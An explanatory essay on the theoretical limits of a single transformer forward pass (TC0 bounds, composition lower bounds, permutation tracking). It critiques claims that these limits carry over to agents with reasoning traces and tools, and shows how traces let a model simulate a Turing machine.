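# Do the limits of a single forward pass apply to AI systems with reasoning traces, tools and memory?

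## What is a single forward pass, and what has been proved about it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a neural-network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer produces text one small piece at a time, and it computes each piece in a forward pass, a calculation with a fixed number of stages. Because that number is fixed, theorists have proved that a single pass cannot solve some problems, though most of these proofs rely on a widely held but unproved assumption. Critics cite the proofs against chatbots and coding agents, but these systems run thousands of passes and also use other software, so whether the proofs apply to them depends on exactly what was proved.

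### From text to the next token

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard form of the calculation. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A prompt of n tokens becomes n columns of numbers.

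The columns then go through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between columns. For column i, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every column j, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key, measures how well the query and key match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and column i receives the weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned numbers. A small feed-forward network then transforms each column separately. In the models behind today's chatbots, a column receives values only from itself and earlier columns, a restriction called masking.

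After the last layer, the model converts the final column into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. After "The capital of France is", it will almost certainly pick "Paris". The software appends the new token to the text and runs all the layers again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is one forward pass. If F(w) is the token that one pass yields from the text w, then generation repeatedly replaces w with w followed by F(w).

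A deployed system adds several parts to the loop. A reasoning model is trained to work at length before it answers. It first writes a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), whose tokens later passes read as input. Tools such as calculators, code interpreters and solvers do work outside the network. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. External memory consists of files, databases or notes that the system can read and write. The harness also selects what to keep when the text outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. The impossibility theorems below apply to a single forward pass, without any of these parts.

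### Why a longer prompt adds width and no depth

In a model with 28 layers, one pass on a prompt of 100 tokens updates 2,800 columns, 100 in each layer. On a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it updates 2.8 million, and attention compares about a million times as many pairs of columns. The serial depth of a pass is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result. It is 28 layers for both prompts, because the extra work for the longer one happens in parallel.

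Transformers were designed so that hardware can process every position of a training text at once, which is a large part of why training on enormous amounts of text is affordable. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculated that this parallelism limits what a model can compute, and that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They proved a result only for transformers, and stating it takes a little complexity theory.

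Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the size n of the input. Growth is polynomial if the amount of computation stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the n variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

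TC0 is a much smaller class, defined by circuits instead of algorithms. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. For example, deciding whether most of n voters voted yes is in TC0, because a single majority gate can do it for any n. Less obviously, TC0 circuits can add n numbers of n bits each. A TC0 circuit for a longer input may have many more gates, but its depth can't exceed the same fixed limit, just as the 28-layer model has 28 layers however long its input is.

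### A pass lies within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if every number inside a transformer has at most c·log n bits of precision, for some constant c, then a family of threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reproduce its forward pass exactly. Any problem that one pass can solve is therefore in TC0.

The proof goes layer by layer. An operation on a handful of values, such as the match between one query and one key, has an input of only about log n bits, where n is the prompt length. It therefore has only polynomially many possible inputs (ten bits allow 1,024), so a circuit can hold the complete table of answers and look up the right one at depth 3. Attention also has to add up n weighted values, which threshold circuits can do at a constant depth a. Merrill and Sabharwal combine these steps to get a depth of 9 + 2a for each layer and 3 + (9 + 2a)·L for a transformer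 of L layers, which does not depend on n.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows. It also assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for a column to point to any position in the text but not enough to pack the whole text into one column. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable had assumed unlimited precision. Real models use 16 or 32 bits however long the prompt is, so the theorem allows more precision than they have once the input is long enough. The theorem concerns exact solutions on inputs that are "large enough", and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short inputs. The theorem also covers only a single pass. They note that a decoder that conditions on its own earlier output violates their formal setup, and a model does this when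 it writes a reasoning trace.

The theorem gives an upper bound on what one pass can compute. To conclude that one pass cannot solve a given problem, one must also know that the problem lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal list linear equations and SAT, among others, as problems that a pass cannot solve perfectly, but the first claim assumes that TC0 differs from P and the second that it differs from NP. Nobody has proved either assumption. For simpler problems, the usual assumption is that TC0 differs from NC1, a class that allows the depth of the circuit to grow with the logarithm of n. Most theorists believe this, but it was still unproved in October 2026, when *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) stated it as an assumption.

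A proof is still far off. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) points out that the best known lower bounds against TC0 circuits of depth d show only that certain problems need slightly more than n wires. A circuit that imitates a single attention layer already has about n² wires, so these bounds don't rule out anything a transformer might do.

### Five cups

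The standard example of a problem beyond one pass, if the conjecture holds, is finding the running product of n permutations of five objects. This is like watching somebody shuffle five cups n times and working out where each cup ends up. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses this similarity to connect the problem to tracking shuffled objects in video.

Write a shuffle as five digits, where the first digit is the new place of the cup in place 1, the second is the new place of the cup in place 2, and so on. The shuffle 21345 swaps the first two cups and leaves the rest alone. Here are four shuffles in a row, with the combined effect after each:

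| Step | Shuffle | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345 | 21345 |
| 2 | 13452 | 31452 |
| 3 | 42315 | 34152 |
| 4 | 23451 | 45213 |

The cup that starts in place 1 moves to place 2, then to place 3, stays there in the third shuffle, and ends in place 4, which is why the last entry, 45213, begins with 4.

The order of the shuffles matters, since swapping the first two changes their product from 31452 to 23451. Order doesn't affect a sum, and a threshold circuit can use that fact to add n numbers all at once instead of in a chain of n steps. No such shortcut is known for tracking five cups.

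How the shuffles are grouped, however, does not affect the result. Shuffles 3 and 4 combine into 53421, and applying that to 31452 gives 45213 again. So one can combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. Four shuffles take two rounds, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, which puts the problem in NC1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot add a round each time the list doubles in length.

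In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as anything in NC1, a result that *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) applies to neural networks. Every other NC1 problem can be translated into a product of permutations by very simple means, so a TC0 circuit that tracked the cups would make TC0 and NC1 equal. State tracking also includes following who holds what in a story, or what value a variable has after a series of assignments. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its test case because other state-tracking tasks in the same family can be converted into them.

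If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer of fixed depth has some number of shuffles beyond which it must get at least one sequence wrong in a single pass. The theorem does not give that number. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle for any regular language, meaning a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Tracking the cups falls into this class because five cups have only 120 arrangements. A suitable transformer with 32 layers, the depth of many small models, can handle inputs of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, it can handle about 440,000, which is longer than most prompts.

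These proofs show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but training may not find them. In experiments on hard regular languages, though, the depth a model needed for training to succeed grew roughly as the theory predicts. The TC0 theorem alone is therefore no reason to expect a deep model to fail at the cups problem when the prompt is of ordinary length.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

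Chen and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It concerns sequential function composition, a chain of table lookups in which each lookup needs the previous result.

Suppose a prompt contains a table of each department's manager in each year, then a table of each employee's department, then one employee's name, and finally a year. The question is who managed that employee in that year. The first lookup finds the employee's department, and the second uses the department and the year to find the manager. The formal task has L such lookups, with the tables in reverse order of use and the query at the end.

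The order is what makes the task hard. Because of masking, the columns for the manager table do their work before anything is known about the employee or the year, and they cannot prepare the one entry that will matter. Later columns have to fetch the information, and in each layer a column can take in only a limited number of bits. With H attention heads of width d and numbers of p bits, that limit is on the order of H·d·p. Chen and colleagues model the layers as rounds of messages between players who each hold one table. They then show by induction that after L rounds the last player still cannot tell apart some inputs with different answers. Their theorem is that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the task with L lookups whenever

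H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With one more layer, L + 1 in total, a very small network can solve the same task. So can a single layer that is allowed to write out the intermediate results.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had earlier covered one layer and two functions, provided the functions' domain is larger than the layer's parameters. Chen and colleagues used the masking to prove their bound for several layers unconditionally, which some researchers had suspected would first require a breakthrough on circuits. They also show that a comparable bound for transformers without masking would imply such a breakthrough.

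### Where the bound starts to apply

The exponent in the formula, 2^(−4L), is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, and it shrinks by a factor of 16 with each further layer. A very small power of n exceeds a fixed number only when n is enormous.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, turned the inequality round to find the shortest prompt to which it applies:

n* = (H·d·p)^(2^(4L)).

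Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models in the study, is openly available and has 28 layers. It has 28 heads of width 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so H·d·p is 57,344. The outer exponent is 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³. The inequality therefore rules nothing out until the prompt reaches roughly 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with about 2.5 × 10³⁴ digits. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the threshold is 10^(10^77.8) tokens. Even for a single layer of the smaller model's width, it is about 10⁷⁶ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window.

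None of this is an error in the theorem. Chen and colleagues set out to show how depth and width trade off as inputs grow without end, and the input length at which the effect begins does not matter for that purpose. It does matter when someone cites the theorem to explain why a particular model failed at a particular puzzle. The inequality does not hold for these models at any length that a computer could store, so the theorem does not explain the failure. Kurtulush preregistered the study's hypotheses as predictions of the bound, but later described the bound as only "conceptual motivation".

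The practical limits of a single pass have to be measured. Kurtulush gave models school-level word problems from the GSM8K test set and allowed them only 32 tokens, too few to write out any working. Although the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 54% on problems that took one calculation to 18% on those that took four to six, and 7% on those that took seven or more. The last group had only 14 problems. When the model could write a trace, its accuracy stayed above 91% in every group. An answer of several tokens takes several passes, so this is not quite a test of one pass. A trace also gives the model more computation of every kind, and Kurtulush concedes that the experiment cannot separate that effect from the benefit of serial steps.

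TC0 is a poor guide to where such failures begin. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of five large pretrained models, with reasoning switched off, on inputs of 8 to 128 items. They counted a task as solved if at least one model scored 90% or more at the largest size, after correction for guessing. Membership in TC0 correctly predicted the outcome for only 4 of 17 tasks. The other 13 were all tasks that a TC0 circuit can do but none of the models solved.

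The explanation is partly that TC0 is a loose upper bound, which includes problems that no real transformer can express, and partly training. Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. On parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), these scored between 50% and 59% on their own training examples, even with strings of eight bits and 65,536 examples. A transformer that computes parity exists, so they suspect that the optimisation failed to find it. The large models also failed at majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones), which a TC0 circuit can compute with one gate. The small transformers learned majority, and could still solve it on strings eight times as long as those they had trained on.

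## Does a limit on one pass carry over to a system that runs many?

An agent (a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) runs thousands of forward passes, and a limit on the operations in each pass does not limit the total. Critics still often reason from the limits of one pass to the limits of a whole system. Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the fullest case for this inference in *Hallucination Stations*. They count the operations in a forward pass and argue that no agent can perform or check a task that needs more. Their argument would have other faults even if the total were limited.

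Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin posted the six-page paper in July 2025 with a note that they would submit it to AAAI-26, an academic AI conference. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

### The argument from counting operations

Sikka and Sikka's argument starts with how much computation attention takes. On a prompt of N tokens, attention compares about N² pairs of columns, and each comparison multiplies two lists of d numbers. One pass therefore takes O(N²·d) operations, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than N²·d, apart from a constant factor. Their intuition is that if a prompt describes a task that takes more computation than this, a language model cannot carry it out correctly.

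They generalize this in Theorem 1. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes at least n³ steps, where n is the size of the task and is smaller than N, they claim that a language model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate, meaning that it will present something false as true. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, that theorem guarantees that a computer with enough extra time can solve some problems it could not solve without it.

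Sikka and Sikka then apply the claim to agents that check other agents. They argue that one agent cannot reliably verify another's result on a task that takes n³ steps, because verification would also take n³ steps and both agents have the same limit of N²·d.

They argue that the limit also applies to reasoning models, for two reasons. First, a single pass still produces each step of the trace, so a step that needs more computation than a pass can perform will fail. Second, the number of tokens a model may spend on its trace is far smaller than many tasks require. As evidence, they cite experiments in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles.

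### The count leaves out the answer

The N in N²·d is the length of the prompt. The model then writes an answer, and each token of the answer takes another pass, so even a chatbot without a reasoning trace runs about 500 passes to write 500 tokens.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods for software, commented on *Hallucination Stations* on the discussion site Lobsters. He compared the paper's argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. The work per cycle is fixed, but sorting takes many cycles, and each cycle works on what the earlier ones left in memory. Similarly, each pass of a language model reads the tokens that earlier passes produced.

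Sikka and Sikka's own figures can be used to calculate the size of the omission. They count 109,243,372,873 operations for a model to process a 17-token prompt, or about 6.4 billion per token. If the model then writes 10,000 more tokens, each needs at least another 6.4 billion, because every new token goes through all the same layers. (Masking leaves the results for earlier tokens unchanged, so the software can store them instead of computing them again.) The extra tokens add at least 64 trillion operations, 588 times as many as the prompt needed.

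N²·d greatly underestimates the number of operations for a short prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B, the 28-layer model from the previous section, has columns of 3,584 numbers. For 17 tokens, N²·d comes to about 29 million over all its layers, less than a thousandth of the 109 billion operations that Sikka and Sikka report. Most of the operations for a short prompt transform each column separately. Attention takes more operations than these transformations only when the text is long.

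If the model writes a trace of T tokens after a prompt of N tokens, attention takes on the order of (N + T)²·d operations over the whole response. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a trace of 10,000, this is about 10,000 times as many as for the prompt alone. A task with a long running time needs a long trace if the model does all the work in writing, but the length of the prompt does not determine the length of the trace.

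Wayne goes too far in the other direction when he adds that enough predictions can eventually solve any decidable problem (one that some algorithm can always settle). That would take unlimited storage and no uncorrected mistakes, but deployed models have finite context windows and make mistakes. His comparison shows that the limit on one pass is not a limit on the whole system, though it doesn't show what a real system can do.

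Sikka and Sikka are right that each step is still one pass, and some steps may be too hard for a single pass. But the algorithm usually determines how large the steps are. In the five-cup example, a model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle only has to combine one arrangement with one shuffle at a time. There are 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible shuffles, so 14,400 cases cover every step, whether the list has ten shuffles or ten million.

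### Many cubic tasks fit within the budget

Even for a single pass, a task that takes n³ steps need not exceed N²·d, because n and N measure different things. Sikka and Sikka use the example of multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. The school method uses n multiplications to compute each of the n² entries in the result, so it takes n³ multiplications in all.

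But the prompt has to contain both matrices. Each has n² entries, and each entry takes up at least one token, so the prompt's length N is at least 2n². The supposed limit N²·d is then at least 4n⁴·d, which is larger than n³ for every n. With n = 100, computing the product takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. The prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, even before multiplying by d.

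The model can also produce the result over many passes. The answer has n² entries, so writing it takes at least n² passes. A pass that produces one entry only has to do n multiplications and add the results. For n = 100, that is 100 multiplications, compared with a million for the whole result.

On one reading of Theorem 1, the prompt really is too short for the task. A prompt can state a large number in a few digits, as in "apply this rule a million times and give the result". The task may then take far more than N²·d steps, and if no shortcut exists, one pass cannot perform it. This argument is sound for one pass, but for the whole system it means only that the million steps have to be run in the trace or in a program that the model calls. It also covers only tasks whose size is given as a number, so it doesn't apply to the example, where the matrices have to be written out in full.

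How hard a problem is for one pass depends on how many steps must be done in sequence, not on the total number of steps. Following n shuffles of five cups takes only n simple steps, far fewer than N²·d. Yet if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for every n, because the steps depend on one another. Matrix multiplication takes more steps, n³, but all the entries can be worked out at the same time. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply pairs of numbers and add up long lists, so the problem lies in TC0. A trained model may still fail to multiply large matrices correctly in one pass. Altabaa and colleagues found many TC0 tasks that large models failed.

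### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The time hierarchy theorem is correct, but it does not apply to the tasks Sikka and Sikka have in mind. Its proof constructs a hard problem specifically to establish the theorem.

Number all possible programs. Now define a task as follows: given the number k, run program k on the input k for a set number of steps, and if it finishes with yes or no, give the opposite answer. Suppose that program 57 always finishes within the set number of steps. On the input 57, the correct answer is by definition the opposite of the one program 57 gives, so program 57 gets that input wrong. The same happens to every other program that keeps within the limit. But a program with somewhat more time can do the task, because it only has to run the given program and reverse the answer. (The full proof adds some care about very short inputs and about the cost of running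 one program inside another.)

For every time limit, there is some problem that can't be solved within it. This is true of a single forward pass, an agent with a million-token budget, and a data centre that runs for a year. This is no reason to expect AI systems to struggle with contracts, travel plans or software, because nobody has shown that those tasks resemble the problem constructed to exceed the limit.

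Applying the theorem to a particular task requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can do the task in fewer than a given number of steps. Sikka and Sikka instead use the running time of a known method, which is only an upper bound. For matrix multiplication, it shows that n³ steps are enough, but they are not necessary. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of steps grows as about n^2.81, and later methods have brought the exponent below 2.38. Nobody has ruled out a method that comes close to n², the number of steps needed just to write the answer.

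The proof does not show that a system must "hallucinate". A system that lacks the time to solve a problem cannot always give the right answer, but it can still say that it does not know. For the same reason, Futurism reports, researchers at OpenAI rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, although they accepted that accuracy would never reach 100 percent. Futurism also points out that popular chatbots rarely abstain. That is a good criticism, but it concerns how companies train chatbots, not how many operations a pass contains.

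### Twenty cities

The time needed to solve the travelling-salesperson problem, another of Sikka and Sikka's examples, depends heavily on the method. A salesperson has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. The obvious method is to try every order. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, there are 19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1 possible orders, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost four years.

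Dynamic programming, which saves the answers to smaller problems and reuses them, avoids most of this work. Suppose one route goes from home to A, B and then C, and another goes to B, A and then C. Both visit the same cities and end at C, so the remaining choices are identical, and only the shorter route can be part of the best one. The program therefore stores only the shortest length for each combination of visited cities and last city. With 20 cities, there are about a million sets of visited cities and at most 20 last cities for each, and finding each length takes at most 20 comparisons. The total is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which the same computer can do in less than half a second.

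No known method for the travelling salesman problem avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. With dynamic programming, each additional city roughly doubles the work. But particular instances can be much easier. In 2006 a team used the solver Concorde to prove that a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible, which took more than a century of processor time.

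Sikka and Sikka's objection about token budgets is a serious one here for a model that has to write out every step. At one token per step, even the better method would take about 400 million tokens, more than 1,500 times the 256,000-token context window from the previous section. But a model that can run code only needs to write a program of a few dozen lines, which is no longer for 20 cities than for five, and an ordinary processor carries out the steps.

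The objection is therefore about quantities, and it has no general answer. Whether a budget is too small depends on the task, the method, how much the model may write, and whether other software can do part of the work. A theorem about how much computation one pass takes does not determine any of these.

### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

The claim about agents checking agents also mistakenly applies the limit on one pass to a whole agent, even though the second agent can run many passes. It is also based on the assumption that checking an answer takes as long as finding it, which Wayne calls a conflation of solving time and verification time. In SAT, for example, a proposed assignment is quick to check even when no known method finds a satisfying one quickly.

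Matrix multiplication is a counterexample from Sikka and Sikka's own list. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. To test a claim that A times B equals C, the checker picks a random list x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C times x. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the check takes about 3n².

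If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With x = (1, 1), B times x is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The claimed product times x is also (41, 93), so it passes. If its last entry were wrongly given as 51, the second number would be 94 and the product would fail the check. A check with x = (1, 0) would miss this error because that x ignores the second column. A wrong product passes a random check with probability at most one half, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. For n = 1,000, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while all 20 checks together take about 60 million.

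Sikka and Sikka do have a point about answers that are hard to check. To check that a route through 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, one only has to add up 20 distances. Checking that it is the shortest possible route means ruling out every alternative, and no quick general method for doing so is known. An agent's claim that its plan is the best is hard to check for the same reason. But many checks that matter in practice are easier, such as whether a program passes its tests or a schedule has no clashes.

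None of this shows that one language model is a good judge of another. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some companies already rely on one model to check another, which is "an accident waiting to happen" according to the headline. Two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, and a checker may approve an answer because it is well written. These are good reasons for caution, but they would apply equally to tasks that fit easily into one pass.

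### How the claim spread

The paper drew little attention until Wired interviewed Vishal Sikka about it in January 2026. Futurism's report on the interview quotes him saying of language models, "There is no way they can be reliable." He also agreed with the interviewer that people should give up the idea of AI agents running nuclear power plants. Futurism added that the level of complexity at which models fail is "pretty low", but an argument about growth rates does not establish any such level. In Poland, Geekweek wrote in *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* (roughly, "AI will hit a wall. They have proved that it cannot grow forever") that Sikka and Sikka had mathematical proof that agents must fail above a certain level of difficulty.

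A June 2026 opinion piece in Financial Express accepts the ceiling and tries to answer the engineers. It repeats the original mistake by describing a transformer as performing a finite amount of computation "for each response". The amount is fixed for each token at a given text length, and a response can have any number of tokens up to the provider's limit.

The piece argues more convincingly that tools only move the difficulty elsewhere. Before a code interpreter can do a calculation, the model has to select the tool and describe the problem correctly, and both steps happen inside the transformer. A model that doesn't detect that a problem is too hard for it may never call the tool.

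That can happen, but counting operations gives no reason to think it must. Deciding to use a calculator is usually much easier than doing the calculation. A model can tell that 48,213 × 7,906 calls for a calculator just by recognising a multiplication of large numbers. The harness can also run some tools automatically, such as a set of tests after every change to a program. Experiments have to measure how often models fail to call a tool or give it the wrong problem. The piece itself recommends systems that combine language models with formal verification, conventional software and human experts.

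Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, a business-software company, made a similar argument about its agents. Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, a summary of an article in The Register, reports him saying that they rely less on a language model than the agents Sikka and Sikka examined, so that study's conclusions do not apply to them. Other software can do work that the model cannot. But Zavery's company sells these agents, and their lower reliance on a model does not show how reliable they are.

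Vishal Sikka accepts the general point. Futurism reports that he told Wired the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" (a large language model on its own), and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". His claim is much weaker than the paper's, which extends the limitation to agents built on language models. But it is still too strong for a pure language model that can write a long trace, because even without added components, such a model performs far more computation than a single pass allows.

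## Which limits disappear when the model can write a long reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace removes the limit on serial depth, but only if the trace is long enough and its later tokens depend on earlier ones. That limit is why a single pass cannot track the five cups through every list of shuffles.

Within a pass, information only moves up from layer to layer. If a result first appears in layer 28 of a 28-layer model, layer 5 cannot use it in that pass or any later one unless the model writes it as a token, which enters the first layer of the next pass. A trace of 1,000 tokens can therefore contain a chain of about 28,000 layers, each depending on the result of the one before.

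A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a column holds thousands of numbers. Later passes can still look up the columns that earlier passes computed, so the token doesn't have to carry all the information forward.

For the cups, the trace can list the arrangement after each shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this method works for every regular language. For an input of n tokens, the model writes n + 1 tokens.

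The hard part of their proof is how the model finds the right shuffle in the prompt. To write the fifth arrangement, a pass has to fetch the fifth shuffle, so it must match a position in the trace with a position in the prompt. Attention computes averages, so it can supply a count only as a fraction, and the denominator differs from column to column. Merrill and Sabharwal turn a pair (x, y) into the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and rescale it to length one. Rescaling cancels any common factor, so (5/12, 1/12) and (5/40, 1/40) give the same vector as (5, 1). The attention score for two counts is then exactly 1 if they are equal and lower otherwise.

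However, neighbouring counts get almost the same score. The score is 0.997 for 3 and 4, and for 300 and 301 it is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1, which 16-bit precision cannot distinguish from 1. The proof therefore lets precision grow with the logarithm of the text length. It also uses idealised attention that ignores all but the highest score. The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but real models probably find their place in some other way.

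### Simulating a Turing machine

The same method works for much more than cups. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells and a head that is on one cell at a time. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in that cell and looks up a rule for that symbol and its current state. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. A Turing machine can run any algorithm that an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

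For example, a machine can add one to the binary number 1011 (eleven). The digits are in cells 1 to 4, and the head starts on cell 4. In its first state, the machine changes each 1 to a 0 and moves left until it reaches a 0. It changes that 0 to a 1 and switches to a second state, in which it moves right to the end of the number without changing anything.

| Step | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves |
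|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 6 | 5 | blank | blank | stops |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

A transformer can imitate this machine by writing one token per step. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the move. The trace never contains a copy of the tape, so each pass has to work out what the head is reading. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how it does this. For step 4, it goes as follows:

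1. Attention adds up the earlier moves. The head started on cell 4 and went left, left and right, so it is now on cell 3.
2. Attention finds the most recent step at which the head was on cell 3, which is step 2.
3. The token for step 2 records that the machine wrote a 0 there, so the head now reads 0, although the original input had a 1 in that cell.
4. The feed-forward network looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the token for step 4.

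If the head is visiting a cell for the first time, the pass reads the original input instead. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the input on a separate tape, which makes little difference here. Attention searches all earlier columns at once, so these operations take the same number of layers no matter how many steps the machine has run. Simulating a machine for t steps therefore takes a trace of t tokens, plus the output tokens.

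### How the gain depends on the length of the trace

A trace whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length n adds almost no computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model with such a trace can solve only problems that a machine can solve with about log n bits of working memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound, which puts the model back within TC0. For a prompt of a million tokens, log n is about 20. If each token of the trace has two possible values, there are only about a million possible traces, and a circuit can test all of them in parallel and select the one that the model would have written.

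With a trace of about n tokens, a transformer can recognize every regular language, including the cups problem, and do anything else that a Turing machine can do in a number of steps proportional to n. With about n² tokens, it can decide whether a directed graph (a network of one-way links) has a route from one point to another.

If the length of the trace can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Any polynomial-time algorithm can run on a Turing machine in polynomially many steps, and the trace can record those steps. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time, because attention makes only about (n + t)² comparisons for a trace of t tokens. A transformer with a trace can therefore solve linear equations, which it cannot do in a single pass if TC0 and P differ.

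A trace of polynomial length can still be very long. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a trace of n² tokens would be 100 million tokens long, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice.

### The assumptions matter

Besides idealised attention, the Turing-machine proof assumes slightly unusual masking, in which a column cannot read itself, and layers that can normalise a selected part of a column. The idealised attention does not seem essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if their traces have no length limit and their precision grows logarithmically.

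In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a narrower result about arithmetic expressions in which numbers wrap around after some prime, like hours on a clock. A transformer of fixed depth can evaluate these expressions with a reasoning trace, but it cannot do so in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues assumed in 2024 that a model's numerical precision stays fixed however long the text is. A single pass then lies within AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, so a single pass of fixed depth must fail on long strings. A model that writes "odd" or "even" after each bit can handle a string of any length. Under this assumption, the benefit of a trace therefore does not depend on any conjecture. Li and colleagues also proved that a trace of T tokens is enough for any problem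 that a circuit of T gates can solve, because each pass can work out one gate from values already in the trace.

*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a trace doesn't let the model recognise any more patterns in the input. Its transformers have fixed precision and no encoding of position, and a separate network reads the input. That network can count how often each token occurs, up to some maximum, but can't detect the order. It can recognise a text with exactly five a's, but not one with more a's than b's. If the model writes forever, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice. No trace could help such a model with the cups, because it has no information about the order of the shuffles. Chatbots encode position and don't have the separate network, so the result doesn't apply to them.

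The table below compares the limits for standard problems. NL is a class between NC1 and P, and the graph problem is among the hardest problems in it.

| Problem | One pass of fixed depth | Trace that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Product of n permutations of five objects | Fails for large n if TC0 ≠ NC1 | About n tokens |
| Value of a Boolean formula of length n, such as (true AND false) OR true | Fails for large n if TC0 ≠ NC1 | About n tokens |
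| Route between two points in a directed graph | Fails for large n if TC0 ≠ NL | About n² tokens |
| Linear equations | Fails for large n if TC0 ≠ P | Polynomially many tokens |
| Chain of L table lookups, in a model with L layers | Fails once H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), with no conjecture needed | One written result per lookup |

The last column says only that some transformer can solve the problem with such a trace. Whether training finds it is a separate question.

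### Dots instead of reasoning

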